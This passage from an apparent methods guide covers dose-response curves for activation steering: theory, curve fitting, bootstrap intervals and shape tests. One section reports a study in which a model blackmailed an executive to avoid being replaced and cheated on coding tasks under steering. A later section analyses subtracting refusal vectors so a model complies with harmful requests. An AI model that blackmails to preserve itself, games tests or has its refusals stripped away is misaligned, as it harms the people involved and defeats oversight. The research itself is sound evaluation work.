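| sad | −1 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both joy words | | 10 | 18 | 31 | 65 | 90 | 98 |

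The probability of "The" peaks at about α = 0.45 and that of "happy" at about 2.1, while that of "ecstatic" keeps rising as α increases. At α = 2 the joy words have most of the probability, but three words are still likely. At α = 4 the model would produce "ecstatic" more than four times out of five. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that intermediate strengths are best, where the model favours the target tokens but hasn't collapsed onto a few of them.

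### The concept as a whole

"Happy" falls after α = 2, but the combined probability of the joy words never does. If P is the combined probability of a concept's tokens, its log-odds change at the rate

d/dα log(P / (1 − P)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

For the target concept this is always positive. Adding up the changes from 0 to α gives a total ν(α), and with r for the log-odds at α = 0,

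P = ½ (1 + tanh((r + ν(α)) / 2))

The paper describes this as a tanh-shaped or sigmoidal curve. The formula alone barely constrains the shape, because some choice of ν would fit any curve between 0 and 1. The useful result is that, for the target concept, the slope of the log-odds never changes sign and never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest M. If the slope stays roughly constant, the log-odds follow a straight line and P follows an ordinary S-curve. In the example, the log-odds at α = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −2.2, −0.8, 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0, which is close to a straight line but slightly steeper at the end. This gives a theoretical reason why Bigelow and colleagues found linear log-odds within a limited range.

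If an off-target concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at extreme strengths in both directions, though it may rise first. (The paper's prose describes a return to the unsteered value, but the theorem and its proof both give a limit of zero.) In the table, "the" follows this pattern. The probability of a concept like "sad", whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, keeps declining as strength increases. A side effect that grows at low strengths may vanish at high ones, so testing only high strengths could miss it.

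The position of each peak also depends on the prompt, because p(z) does. A curve averaged over prompts can therefore have a different shape from the curve for any single prompt. Suppose that half the prompts switch to the new behaviour near α = 2 and the other half near α = 8. Each prompt has a steep S-curve, but the average rises to 50% near α = 2, stays there, and rises again near α = 8. In a sweep that stopped at α = 5, the average would appear to saturate at 50%.

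### Loss near zero and at extreme strengths

Cross-entropy is the loss that language models minimise in training, and it measures how badly a model predicts text. Near α = 0, the theory gives an increase of

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the possible next tokens in each context. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The formula has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, so a small step in either direction costs the same. For the four-word example the variance is 0.39. The formula gives an increase of 0.049 at α = 0.5, where the exact value is 0.052, but at α = 4 it gives 3.2 and the exact value is 4.3.

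Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall, which follows if the model is perfectly trained and tested on the text it was trained on. Real models are imperfect, so weak steering could improve their predictions on some text. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues sometimes found that steering at small strengths, in one direction or the other, slightly improved their measure of answer quality.

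At large strengths the simplified model fails in a different way, because its loss grows without limit. Real transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. They apply it to the input of every attention and feed-forward step, and once more before computing the final token scores. If the experimenter steers at one layer, the residual stream at the end of the network is

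h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Those layers only receive normalised inputs, so R(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. Eventually αv is much larger than the other two terms. The final normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction, which is the same for every prompt.

The table illustrates the effect with the vector (3, 4) from the first worked example and omits R(α) for simplicity. It gives the direction of the steered state for two prompts, as a vector of length 1.

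| Strength α | Prompt with h = (2, −1) | Prompt with h = (−5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, −0.45) | (−0.86, 0.51) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.66) | (0.09, 1.00) |
| 20 | (0.62, 0.79) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| 200 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) |

By α = 200 the two prompts are indistinguishable, and the model would give both the same next-token probabilities. Any curve has to flatten at this point, whether it shows a trait, a loss or a benchmark score. A plateau at very high strengths can mean that the prompt no longer affects the output, so the experimenter has to read some of the generated text before attributing the plateau to saturation of the trait.

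### How well the theory matches real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each concept, a separate model wrote 500 passages that expressed it. The comparison set was another 500 passages, either expressing the opposite concept or generated by the model under test from an empty prompt.

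The predictions about loss were the most accurate. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in every model.

The token curves also had the expected shape. The researchers plotted the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 and found that most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. For joy, these tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". Because the tokens were chosen for being likely at α = 200, the plots provide little evidence about typical tokens. The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M will become the most probable, but this generally held only when the researchers steered at the final layer. When they steered at early layers, the tokens that became most probable were often unrelated to the concept.

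Concept probability matched the prediction less closely. The researchers used 12 prompts and 32 sampled completions per strength, and a judge model marked whether each completion contained the concept. Most curves in the main results were roughly S-shaped, but in the appendix the researchers report only that the prediction was "more often true than false" across the additional tests. Curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and results were less regular in Llama 2. Some curves were irregular because a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated into text with few concept words.

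The curve for "evil" in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose early, dipped and then rose again. The judge was instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. At low strengths the model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Stricter instructions, with examples of sadness and gloomy poetry that should not count, removed much of the early spike. The false spike fits the theory quite well, since loosely related words should peak before closely related ones. But the researchers changed the instructions after seeing that the curve didn't match their prediction, so a test on new concepts, with the judge's instructions fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

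### Trait scores that rise and fall

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different shape. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples and tested coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 gave every answer three scores from 0 to 100, one each for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

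The average trait score followed an inverted U that peaked at low to moderate coefficients. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest coefficients. For most behaviours, the trait score trended downward over the tested range, which means much of that range lay beyond the peak. A minority, mainly formatting and style traits, kept improving with stronger steering.

The inverted U is better supported than the paper's ranking of the categories. In the strength sweep, stock characters and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. But in a later comparison with prompting, steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for stock characters. These results are hard to reconcile unless the comparison used different strengths.

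The position of the peak also depended on how many examples were used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Bas and Novak attribute this to more stable vectors, which is plausible. But they also report that the raw gap between the two sets of activations shrank as the number of examples grew. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to change the activations by the same amount, so some of the shift may come from the difference in vector length.

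Another weakness is that Bas and Novak dropped scores when the judge refused or gave no clear number. If this happened more often with garbled text, the true decline would be steeper than the one they report.

### Why both results can be true

The concept probability in one study can keep rising while the trait score in the other falls because the two judges had different tasks. The judge in the first study would mark an output such as "joy laughter joy joy" as a success because it contains the concept. The other judge, GPT-4.1, used separate scoring instructions for each trait and rated how strongly the whole response showed it. Few judges would give that output a high score for cheerfulness, since a string of related words is a poor example of a cheerful personality.

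The next table uses the combined joy percentages from the four-word example as the share of answers that contain a concept word. The coherence figures are invented. If the two properties are independent, multiplying their shares gives the share of answers with both.

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a concept word | 10% | 31% | 65% | 90% | 98% |
| Coherent | 95% | 90% | 70% | 35% | 10% |
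| Both | 10% | 28% | 46% | 32% | 10% |

The first row is an S-curve and the last an inverted U, although they describe the same answers. This would also explain why stronger steering raised the scores for some formatting traits, since even a garbled answer can have double spacing or many dashes. The studies also used different vectors, models and strengths, so the judges may not account for the whole difference. Scoring one set of outputs with both sets of judge instructions would show how much of it they explain. Until then, it is safer to expect an inverted U for traits that only make sense in a readable answer, and a plateau for traits that a few words can satisfy.

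### Straight lines over a short range

Other researchers report effects nearly proportional to strength. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built vectors for the five concerns in moral foundations theory, a theory from psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measured the model's average rating on a moral questionnaire with a scale of 1 to 5. They calculated this average from the probabilities of the five ratings, so the model wrote no text.

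They tested seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the average residual norm, and fitted a straight line to the change in rating. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the line sloped upwards and had an R² of at least 0.90. All five foundations met this standard in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with slopes, in rating points per unit of α, of 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. The same unit of steering moved the care rating nearly six times as far as the authority rating.

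For each combination, Yu and colleagues tried every layer, discarded those with an R² below 0.90 and kept the one with the steepest slope. Because they chose layers partly for linearity, the figure of 68 out of 70 shows that nearly every combination had at least one layer with a roughly linear response, not that responses are usually linear.

An R² of 0.90 doesn't rule out a curve. A straight line fitted to a standard S-curve that climbs from 5% to 95% across the same seven strengths has an R² of 0.97. The measured effects were also small, and small changes tend to look straight. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 1.42 rating points per unit of relative dose, so the strongest steering moved its average rating by about 0.28 points.

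This range of strengths did little damage to general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, none of the 11 models checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points. At 40% of the residual norm, the worst loss was 5.2 points. The straight lines therefore describe the low end of the dose range, while most of the sweep by Bas and Novak lay beyond the peak, so a single curve could easily include both regions.

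The slopes also varied a lot between models. Instruction tuning raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but in the Qwen models it cut the slope to between a quarter and a half of its original value. A second set of vectors, built from features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts), gave steeper slopes in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the instruction-tuned Llama, these vectors also lowered MMLU scores more, by about 3.4 points at 20%. Even when two curves are straight, the slope for one model or vector is a poor predictor of the slope for another.

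### One formula for several shapes

Xu and colleagues propose a formula for a curve that starts as a straight line and can then level off or fall. They use pairs of prewritten answers to the same question, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second. Utility is the log-odds of the total probability the model gives the pair, used as a proxy for the model's ability to produce a valid answer of either kind.

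Their explanation is that normal activations lie in or near a limited region of the space, and the later layers can only process activations reliably if they are close to it. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region. They call the resulting loss validity decay and model it, for positive strengths, as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the line passes through the region, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Negative strengths have their own three values, because steering is often easier in one direction than in the other. Preference and utility are then

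preference = (aα + b) D(α) + c

utility = b′ D(α) + c′

where a is the slope of the preference curve before decay sets in, and b, c, b′ and c′ are constants. Each equation has its own fitted D. Utility has no term that grows with α, since the researchers assume that a concept vector changes preference but doesn't directly affect the ability to answer. It can only decay.

Near α₀, D is close to 1 and preference is linear in α. Far from α₀, the term aαD(α) behaves like α^(1 − 2p), so it levels off when p = 0.5 and falls back when p is larger. The table shows preference for a = 1, L = 16 and all other constants at zero.

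| Strength α | 1 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.97 | 2.83 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| p = 1 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The two curves are almost the same at α = 1 but differ by a factor of ten at α = 40, so data from low strengths can't show which one a vector will follow. If p were below 0.5, preference would grow without limit as strength increased. Layer normalisation prevents this at extreme strengths, so such a fit could only hold over a limited range of strengths.

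Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to curves from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, on tests of psychopathy and power-seeking and on ten other concepts. For steering vectors, R² was between 0.93 and 0.99 for preference and between 0.97 and 0.99 for utility. The formulas therefore describe the curves well, but the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation behind them. With separate decay values for each direction, the preference formula has up to nine adjustable parameters, so it could fit many smooth curves that have nothing to do with a region of valid activations. The researchers also checked the formulas on test questions, but they refitted them for those questions instead of predicting the new curves from the original fit.

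The utility measure also has a weakness. It depends on the probability of two particular answers, so a steered model that gives a good answer in different words can score badly. Part of the decline in utility may therefore reflect a change in style. The formula is still a useful candidate when fitting a sweep, alongside simpler S-shaped curves.

### When the behaviour changes into something else

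A curve can also fall as steering towards the trait gets stronger, even while the model remains coherent. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers built vectors for 171 emotion words from short stories Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about each one. They then steered the model in a test where it works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

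Steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. The "anger" vector raised the rate at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the entire company, which left it with nothing to use as blackmail. A graph of the blackmail rate against steering strength would therefore show an inverted U. From that graph alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that strong anger steering had broken the model or made it safer. Anthropic's post gives no strengths or rates for this result, so it doesn't show at what strength the rate starts to fall.

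The token theory suggests an explanation for this, although it doesn't cover whole actions. Blackmail may be a moderately angry option that, like "happy" in the four-word example, becomes more likely at first and then less likely as a more extreme option replaces it. If so, the combined rate of all hostile actions would keep rising while blackmail fell. Experimenters can check for this by sorting outputs into several categories at each strength, instead of counting only the behaviour they set out to measure.

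Conversely, behaviour can differ even when the rates are similar. In another test, Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that it could only pass by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating about as much as subtracting the "calm" one. Subtracting "calm" made the model write outbursts in capital letters and openly wonder whether it was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was added, the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of steering in the text.

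## Sweeping one vector and fitting its curve

A sweep needs doses in the right places to distinguish a plateau from a peak, or a straight line from the middle of an S-curve. The experimenter doesn't know those places beforehand, so they usually run a small pilot over a wide range of doses, then a main sweep with most of its doses where the pilot's curve bends.

### Choosing the doses

The pilot should use a logarithmic grid, on which each dose is a fixed multiple of the one before. Useful strengths can differ tenfold between models and vectors, and a grid with equal steps would either skip the low end or need far too many doses. The best relative doses mentioned earlier ran from about 0.055 to 0.5 of the residual norm, so doubling from 0.03 to about 1 is a reasonable start and takes six doses. Forty prompts per dose give a standard error of at most 8 percentage points, which is precise enough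 to find where the curve rises. The pilot should also include zero and a few negative strengths.

*Look Before You Steer* steered models along individual sparse-autoencoder features without first running a pilot to choose the doses. It used coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and recorded each feature's threshold, the smallest of these that raised refusals by 10 percentage points. At one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, 87 of the 100 features had thresholds of 2, 3 or 5, one had a threshold of 10, and 12 never reached the 10-point increase. No feature reached it at the three lowest doses, so those doses added little information, and the gap between 3 and 5 was too wide to separate dozens of features. The paper attributes part of its difficulty in predicting the size of the thresholds to the coarse grid.

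At a late layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold. Their values are right-censored, meaning they are known only to be above 20. The mean threshold reported for that layer, 4.83, covers only the other 54 features, so it underestimates the mean for all 100.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a two-stage sweep. A coarse scan tests strengths from −1 to +1 at each layer and picks the layer with the largest gap between its highest and lowest scores. A finer sweep then covers that layer. The procedure discards any condition in which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This works for finding a good setting, but it cuts off the top of the curve. To map the whole curve, it is better to keep those conditions and mark them.

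Toxicologists have worked out good dose placements that the main sweep can use. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, recommend ten doses: a control at zero, the maximum feasible dose, and eight others spaced evenly on a log scale around the best guess for the midpoint. The control and the maximum each get 19.6% of the observations, and the other eight get 7.6% each. (The abstract gives 4.7% for the eight, but then the shares would not add up to 100%.) With an expected midpoint of 4 and a steepness (explained below) of 3, their formula puts the eight doses at about 1.2, 1.7, 2.4, 3.4, 4.7, 6.6, 9.2 and 12.8.

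In theory, the most efficient design has only four doses, but it depends on a good guess of the curve's parameters. Its efficiency averaged 47% over the wrong guesses that Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider considered, compared with 73% for the ten-dose design. At 47% efficiency, an experiment needs about twice as many observations as the ideal one. Four doses also provide no check on the fit, because a curve with four parameters can usually pass through all four points.

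Two features of steering complicate this advice. In a cell culture, the maximum feasible dose establishes the upper plateau, but the maximum feasible steering strength produces gibberish. The top dose should be near the highest strength at which the text is still usable, which fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' suggestion to search only below the point of clear degeneration. If that strength falls among the other eight doses, the standard design performs poorly and the experimenter needs a custom one. The recommended shares also assume separate observations at every dose. Steering experiments usually repeat the same prompts at every dose, so the placement of the doses probably matters more than the exact shares.

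Negative strengths matter because the unsteered model is often already partway up the curve. If it shows a trait in 40% of answers, the experimenter can only find the lower plateau by subtracting the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to +1.5.

Before fitting any curve, Pinto required at least five doses, a fourfold range between the lowest and highest, and doses on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of dose grids from an earlier project met this standard.

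### The four-parameter logistic

The usual dose-response curve in toxicology is the four-parameter logistic,

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/α)^h)

where y is the outcome, L and U are the lower and upper plateaus, m is the midpoint and h is the steepness. At α = 0 the curve equals L. At α = m it is halfway between the plateaus.

Suppose an invented vector has L = 0.05, U = 0.85, m = 4 and h = 3. At α = 4, the term (m/α)^h is 1, so y = 0.05 + 0.80/2 = 0.45. At α = 8, the term is (1/2)³ = 0.125, so y = 0.05 + 0.80/1.125 = 0.76. Strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give y values of about 0.06, 0.14, 0.45, 0.76 and 0.84.

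At the midpoint, the curve is halfway between its plateaus of 5% and 85%, so 45% of answers show the trait. The share reaches half at a strength of about 4.35. The larger the steepness h, the fewer doses fall on the slope. To rise from 10% to 90% of the way between the plateaus, the curve needs strength to increase by a factor of 81^(1/h). With h = 3 this factor is 4.3, from 1.9 to 8.3, so a grid that doubles the strength at each step has only three doses on the slope. A main sweep would add doses near 3 and 6.

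With 200 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error at the midpoint is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The curve rises by 0.15 per unit of α at that point, so an error of 0.035 in the measured rate would shift the estimated midpoint by about 0.23 if the plateaus were known exactly.

The plateaus are rarely known exactly, and a missing upper plateau harms the fit more than noise does. Suppose the sweep had stopped at α = 4. A different curve, with U = 1, m = 4.48 and h = 2.82, matches the first curve to within 0.002 at α = 0, 1, 2 and 4, but gives 0.97 instead of 0.84 at α = 16. No realistic number of prompts at the lower doses would separate the two curves. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026) reports a similar failure in biology. Thirteen doses of a signalling protein produced no clear S-shape in one type of cell, and the fitted midpoints were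 poorly constrained and misleadingly small.

This form of the logistic comes from chemistry, where doses can't be negative. For a sweep on both sides of zero, the experimenter can use α itself instead of its logarithm:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(α − m)))

Setting L = 0 and U = 1 turns this into a straight line in log-odds with slope k. This simpler form also agrees better with the theory of steering, which predicts roughly straight log-odds over a limited range. Standard software can fit both forms, for example the R package *drc*, which Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015) describe in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*. If the outcome is a yes or no for each prompt, the fit should use the counts, as the kidney inflammation example in *Using R in Regulatory Toxicology* does. Converting percentages to log-odds before fitting fails at 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

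### When other models mislead

The table compares the invented vector's true curve with two alternatives. The middle row is a logistic in α with the same plateaus, midpoint and slope at the midpoint (k = 0.75). The last row is a quadratic, y = a + bα + cα², fitted to the six true values by least squares.

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-parameter logistic (true curve) | 5% | 6% | 14% | 45% | 76% | 84% |
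| Logistic in α | 9% | 13% | 20% | 45% | 81% | 85% |
| Quadratic | −3% | 10% | 22% | 43% | 73% | 85% |

The two logistics are so similar that one sweep of 200 prompts may not show which is right. In only one of Pinto's five cases did the four-parameter logistic have the best score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Pinto measured how far the midpoint moves between chat and agent settings. The choice among five curve formulas changed the estimated size of that movement by up to a factor of three, but its direction stayed the same in all 25 combinations of case and formula. A wrong formula may therefore distort the size of a movement without changing its direction.

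A straight line in log-odds has only two parameters, so a few doses are enough to fit it, but it assumes that the behaviour can go all the way from 0% to 100%. A line through the true values at α = 2 and α = 4 predicts 95% at α = 8, but the true value is 76%. A line in any units also poorly summarises a curve that rises and then falls. The negative slopes that Bas and Novak report for most behaviours do not show the early rise in their inverted U.

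The quadratic is useful over a short range, where almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola. Over a full sweep, it has no plateaus or limits, so it gives impossible values such as the −3% in the table. It also has to reverse direction somewhere, and in this example it peaks at 88% near α = 13.4 and then declines, although the true curve never declines.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the outcome never falls as the dose rises. Wherever the rate drops from one dose to the next, the method averages the two rates, and it repeats this until no drops remain. Readings of 10%, 30%, 26% and 50% become 10%, 28%, 28% and 50%. This is a good choice if the curve is monotonic and the experimenter has no reason to prefer a particular formula. If the curve rises and then falls, the result can be badly wrong. Vector A from the first section scored 10%, 45%, 50%, 50% and 30%, and isotonic regression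 changes this to 10% followed by four readings of 44%, which hides the drop at the highest dose.

A spline joins short polynomial pieces into a smooth curve, so it can rise, flatten and fall. It's the best of these models for showing the data, but its shape depends on how much smoothing the experimenter allows. Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Two-lines* that one amount of smoothing can produce a U-shape that another removes. Six or eight doses also provide very little data for choosing between amounts of smoothing. A sensible plot shows the raw rate at each dose with its error bar, a spline as a visual guide, and the fitted logistic if the raw points support one.

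### Intervals from a bootstrap over prompts

A fitted midpoint should be reported with a confidence interval, but the usual formulas are unreliable when the same prompts appear at every dose. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts avoids this problem. Each repeat draws 200 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 200, and keeps each prompt's answers at every dose together. It then recalculates the rates, refits the curve and records the midpoint. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the recorded midpoints form the interval. Pinto used 10,000 repeats and about 200 prompts per curve.

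Keeping each prompt's answers together preserves the pairing between doses. Resampling answers separately at each dose would usually make differences between doses look less certain than they are.

Some resamples will produce no sensible fit, or a midpoint outside the tested range. Discarding them makes the interval too narrow, so the experimenter should report how many there were. In one of Pinto's checks, a result was inadmissible if more than 10% of resamples had no crossing between tested doses, and one result failed with 12%. Many failures usually mean that the grid needs another dose, and running more resamples won't fix this.

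Pinto's fits dropped incoherent answers, which left only 8 paired prompts at the worst dose in one usable curve. Resampling so few prompts gives little information about a population of prompts, especially when these are the ones whose answers stayed coherent under strong steering. A bootstrap also assumes the chosen formula is right. Its interval doesn't include the differences between formulas described above, so it's worth refitting with at least one alternative. It also doesn't show whether the midpoint lies beyond the dose where the text collapses, as it did in one of Pinto's cases.

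### Testing for a rise, a plateau or a turn

*Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* (Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between comparing the tested doses directly and fitting a curve through them. Dunnett's test is a direct method that compares each dose with the control and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Applied to steering, it can show which strengths have a detectable effect, but not the shape of the curve, because two strengths may both differ from zero strength while the higher one has the smaller effect.

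To test whether a curve is monotonic, the experimenter can compare the raw rates with their isotonic fit. If the true curve never falls, any gap between the two should be due to noise. Simulating many experiments from the isotonic fit shows how large a gap noise typically produces. For vector A, with 200 separate prompts per dose, a monotonic curve would produce a gap as large as the observed one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. If the doses share prompts, the simulation has to preserve the correlation between answers to the same prompt. In a small experiment, passing this test is only weak evidence that the curve is monotonic, because noise can mask real drops.

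Testing for a plateau requires a different approach, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that the curve is flat. In the worked example, the outcome rises from 76% to 84% between α = 8 and α = 16. With 200 separate prompts at each strength, the standard error of this increase is 4.0 percentage points, so a typical sweep would show no significant change at the 5% level, and a researcher might report saturation at α = 8. But the true curve does not come within 5 points of its upper plateau until α = 9.9.

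An equivalence test requires evidence that the curve is flat. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, say 5 points, and accepts a plateau only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. At a rate of 84%, this takes at least about 290 separate prompts per dose, even if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. An 80% chance of confirming a truly flat curve requires about 920 per dose. Using the same prompts at every dose reduces these numbers if answers to a prompt tend to agree across doses.

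Published analyses most often go wrong in identifying turning points. Researchers commonly fit a quadratic and report an inverted U if the squared term is negative and statistically significant. But that result shows only that the curve bends, and a curve that levels off also bends. In the worked example, with 200 separate prompts per dose, the squared term would be more than ten standard errors below zero, even though the true curve never turns.

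Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, finds the same error in a psychology paper. That paper fitted a quadratic to data from 188 pairs of workers and supervisors, and reported that workers are most creative when they use AI moderately. About 38% of the workers were at the low end of the scale, where creativity rose steeply with AI use. A parabola that matches a steep rise followed by a flatter stretch has to bend downwards later, whatever the data there look like. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the low end, the decline at the high end disappeared. A steering sweep on a doubling grid can produce the same error, because most of its doses are also at the low end.

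Simonsohn's alternative fits two separate lines, one to the low doses and one to the high doses, and concludes that the curve turns only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant on its own. For the creativity data, this gave p = 0.81. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates an average slope. The standard errors should allow for unequal noise, because a reader found a case where the original version gave about 20% false positives. This matters for steering because the noise in a percentage is largest near 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%.

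Choosing where to split the doses is awkward. Simonsohn gives a procedure that moves the split to strengthen the weaker line. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019), which covers tests for U-shapes and S-shapes more generally, requires split points that are known in advance or reliably estimated. A pilot makes this easier because the experimenter can use it to fix the split, then run the test on new prompts. The main sweep then needs at least three doses on each side of the split.

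If there are too few doses to fit two lines, the experimenter can still check for a fall by comparing the pilot's best dose with a higher one, prompt by prompt, on new data. Choosing the best dose from the same data used for the comparison would exaggerate the fall, because the highest of several noisy readings is probably high partly by luck.

*Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) proposes resampling the data to express the support for an inverted U as a single number instead of two separate p-values. This method uses the quadratic's coefficients to judge the shape, so it has the problem that Simonsohn describes. Counting the resamples in which the first line slopes up and the second slopes down also gives a single number, and it avoids most of the error.

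### Reading a published refusal sweep

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) provides real data to practise on. The researchers built unit-length vectors from examples of refusal and compliance, and added them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make it refuse harmless requests. They added each vector at layer 16, at the last prompt token and every generated token. The table shows selected results for 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, none of which the unsteered model refused.

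The doses are nominal, and the strength actually added was 1.14 times as large. The refusal rates come from a judge model. An answer counts as degenerate if it repeats itself or gets stuck in a loop.

| Vector | Refused at +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | Degenerate at +6 | Degenerate at +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw 1 | 0% | 16% | 80% | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Whole pool | 0% | 15% | 79% | 92% | 0% | 2% |
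| Do-Not-Answer | 0% | 8% | 30% | 62% | 0% | 1% |
| Consensus, top 128 | 0% | 5% | 42% | 77% | 13% | 34% |
| Min-K%++, top 128 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 52% | 5% | 48% |
| CAA, answer mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 42% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The whole-pool vector uses all available examples, and random draw 1 uses a random subset of them. The consensus and Min-K%++ vectors use the examples with scores that suggest they are most likely to come from a model's training data. Do-Not-Answer and CAA are separate datasets.

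None of these vectors has been shown to saturate on Alpaca. Random draw 1 comes close to the ceiling at +8, but its rate rose by 18 points over the last step, and a single high reading isn't enough to establish a plateau. Saturation does appear on the other two sets of harmless prompts, which were written to resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, the rate for a vector built with a third score, called Gap, rose from 13% without steering to 22%, 59%, 99% and 100%, with no degenerate answers. The last two rates pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

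The midpoint for random draw 1 lies between the grid points +4 and +6. Assuming plateaus at 0% and 100%, a straight line in log-odds through those two readings puts the midpoint at 5.1 and predicts 0.9% at +2 and 98.8% at +8. The four-parameter logistic, with the same plateaus, puts it at 5.0 and predicts 0.1% and 97.2%. The observed rates were 0% and 98%, so we can't tell from these data which formula is better, but the choice barely affects the midpoint.

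The Min-K%++ vector has no usable estimate of its midpoint because its upper plateau is unknown. Its highest reading is 52%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the midpoint is about 7.9 if the curve would eventually reach 100% but about 6.9 if it would level off at 60%. Do-Not-Answer has a milder form of the same problem, since 62% at +8 could be near its plateau or only halfway there. The CAA vector has almost no effect within this range, so its midpoint, if it has one, is above +8.

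On OR-Bench, the other set of prompts that resemble harmful ones, the grid instead lacks low doses. The unsteered model already refused 32% of prompts, and the whole-pool vector raised this to 75% at +2. The midpoint lies between 0 and +2, where the table has no doses. Bodin and colleagues added vectors only on harmless prompts and subtracted them only on harmful ones, so the lower plateau on OR-Bench is also unknown. They ran finer steps than their tables show, and a proper fit should use those.

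Degenerate output rises along with refusal for some vectors but not for others. Between +6 and +8, refusal rose by 18 points for random draw 1 with almost no degeneration. For the Min-K%++ vector, refusal rose by 42 points and degenerate answers by 43. An answer can count as both, which is why the consensus vector's 77% and 34% add up to more than 100%. In a separate count in the paper, the Min-K%++ vector produced a non-degenerate refusal at one or more tested doses for only 27% of prompts, about half its refusal rate in the table at +8. The CAA vector made 42% of answers degenerate but produced hardly any refusals, so degeneration alone doesn't cause refusal.

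Compliance with harmful prompts may have a turning point. When Bodin and colleagues subtracted the whole-pool vector on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, 81% of answers complied at −8, 88% at −10 and 75% at −12. The 13-point drop is about 2.4 standard errors if the prompts are treated as independent, though choosing the peak after seeing the data makes the drop look somewhat stronger than it is. Compliance also fell over the same step for most of the other vectors, including a drop from 81% to 49% for one built from the WildGuardMix dataset. The two-line test isn't possible because only one reported dose lies beyond the peak. The share of degenerate answers for the whole-pool vector rose from 13% to 45% and then 93% over those three doses, so compliance probably fell because the text broke down, not because the model began refusing again.

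## Locating the strengths at which output breaks down

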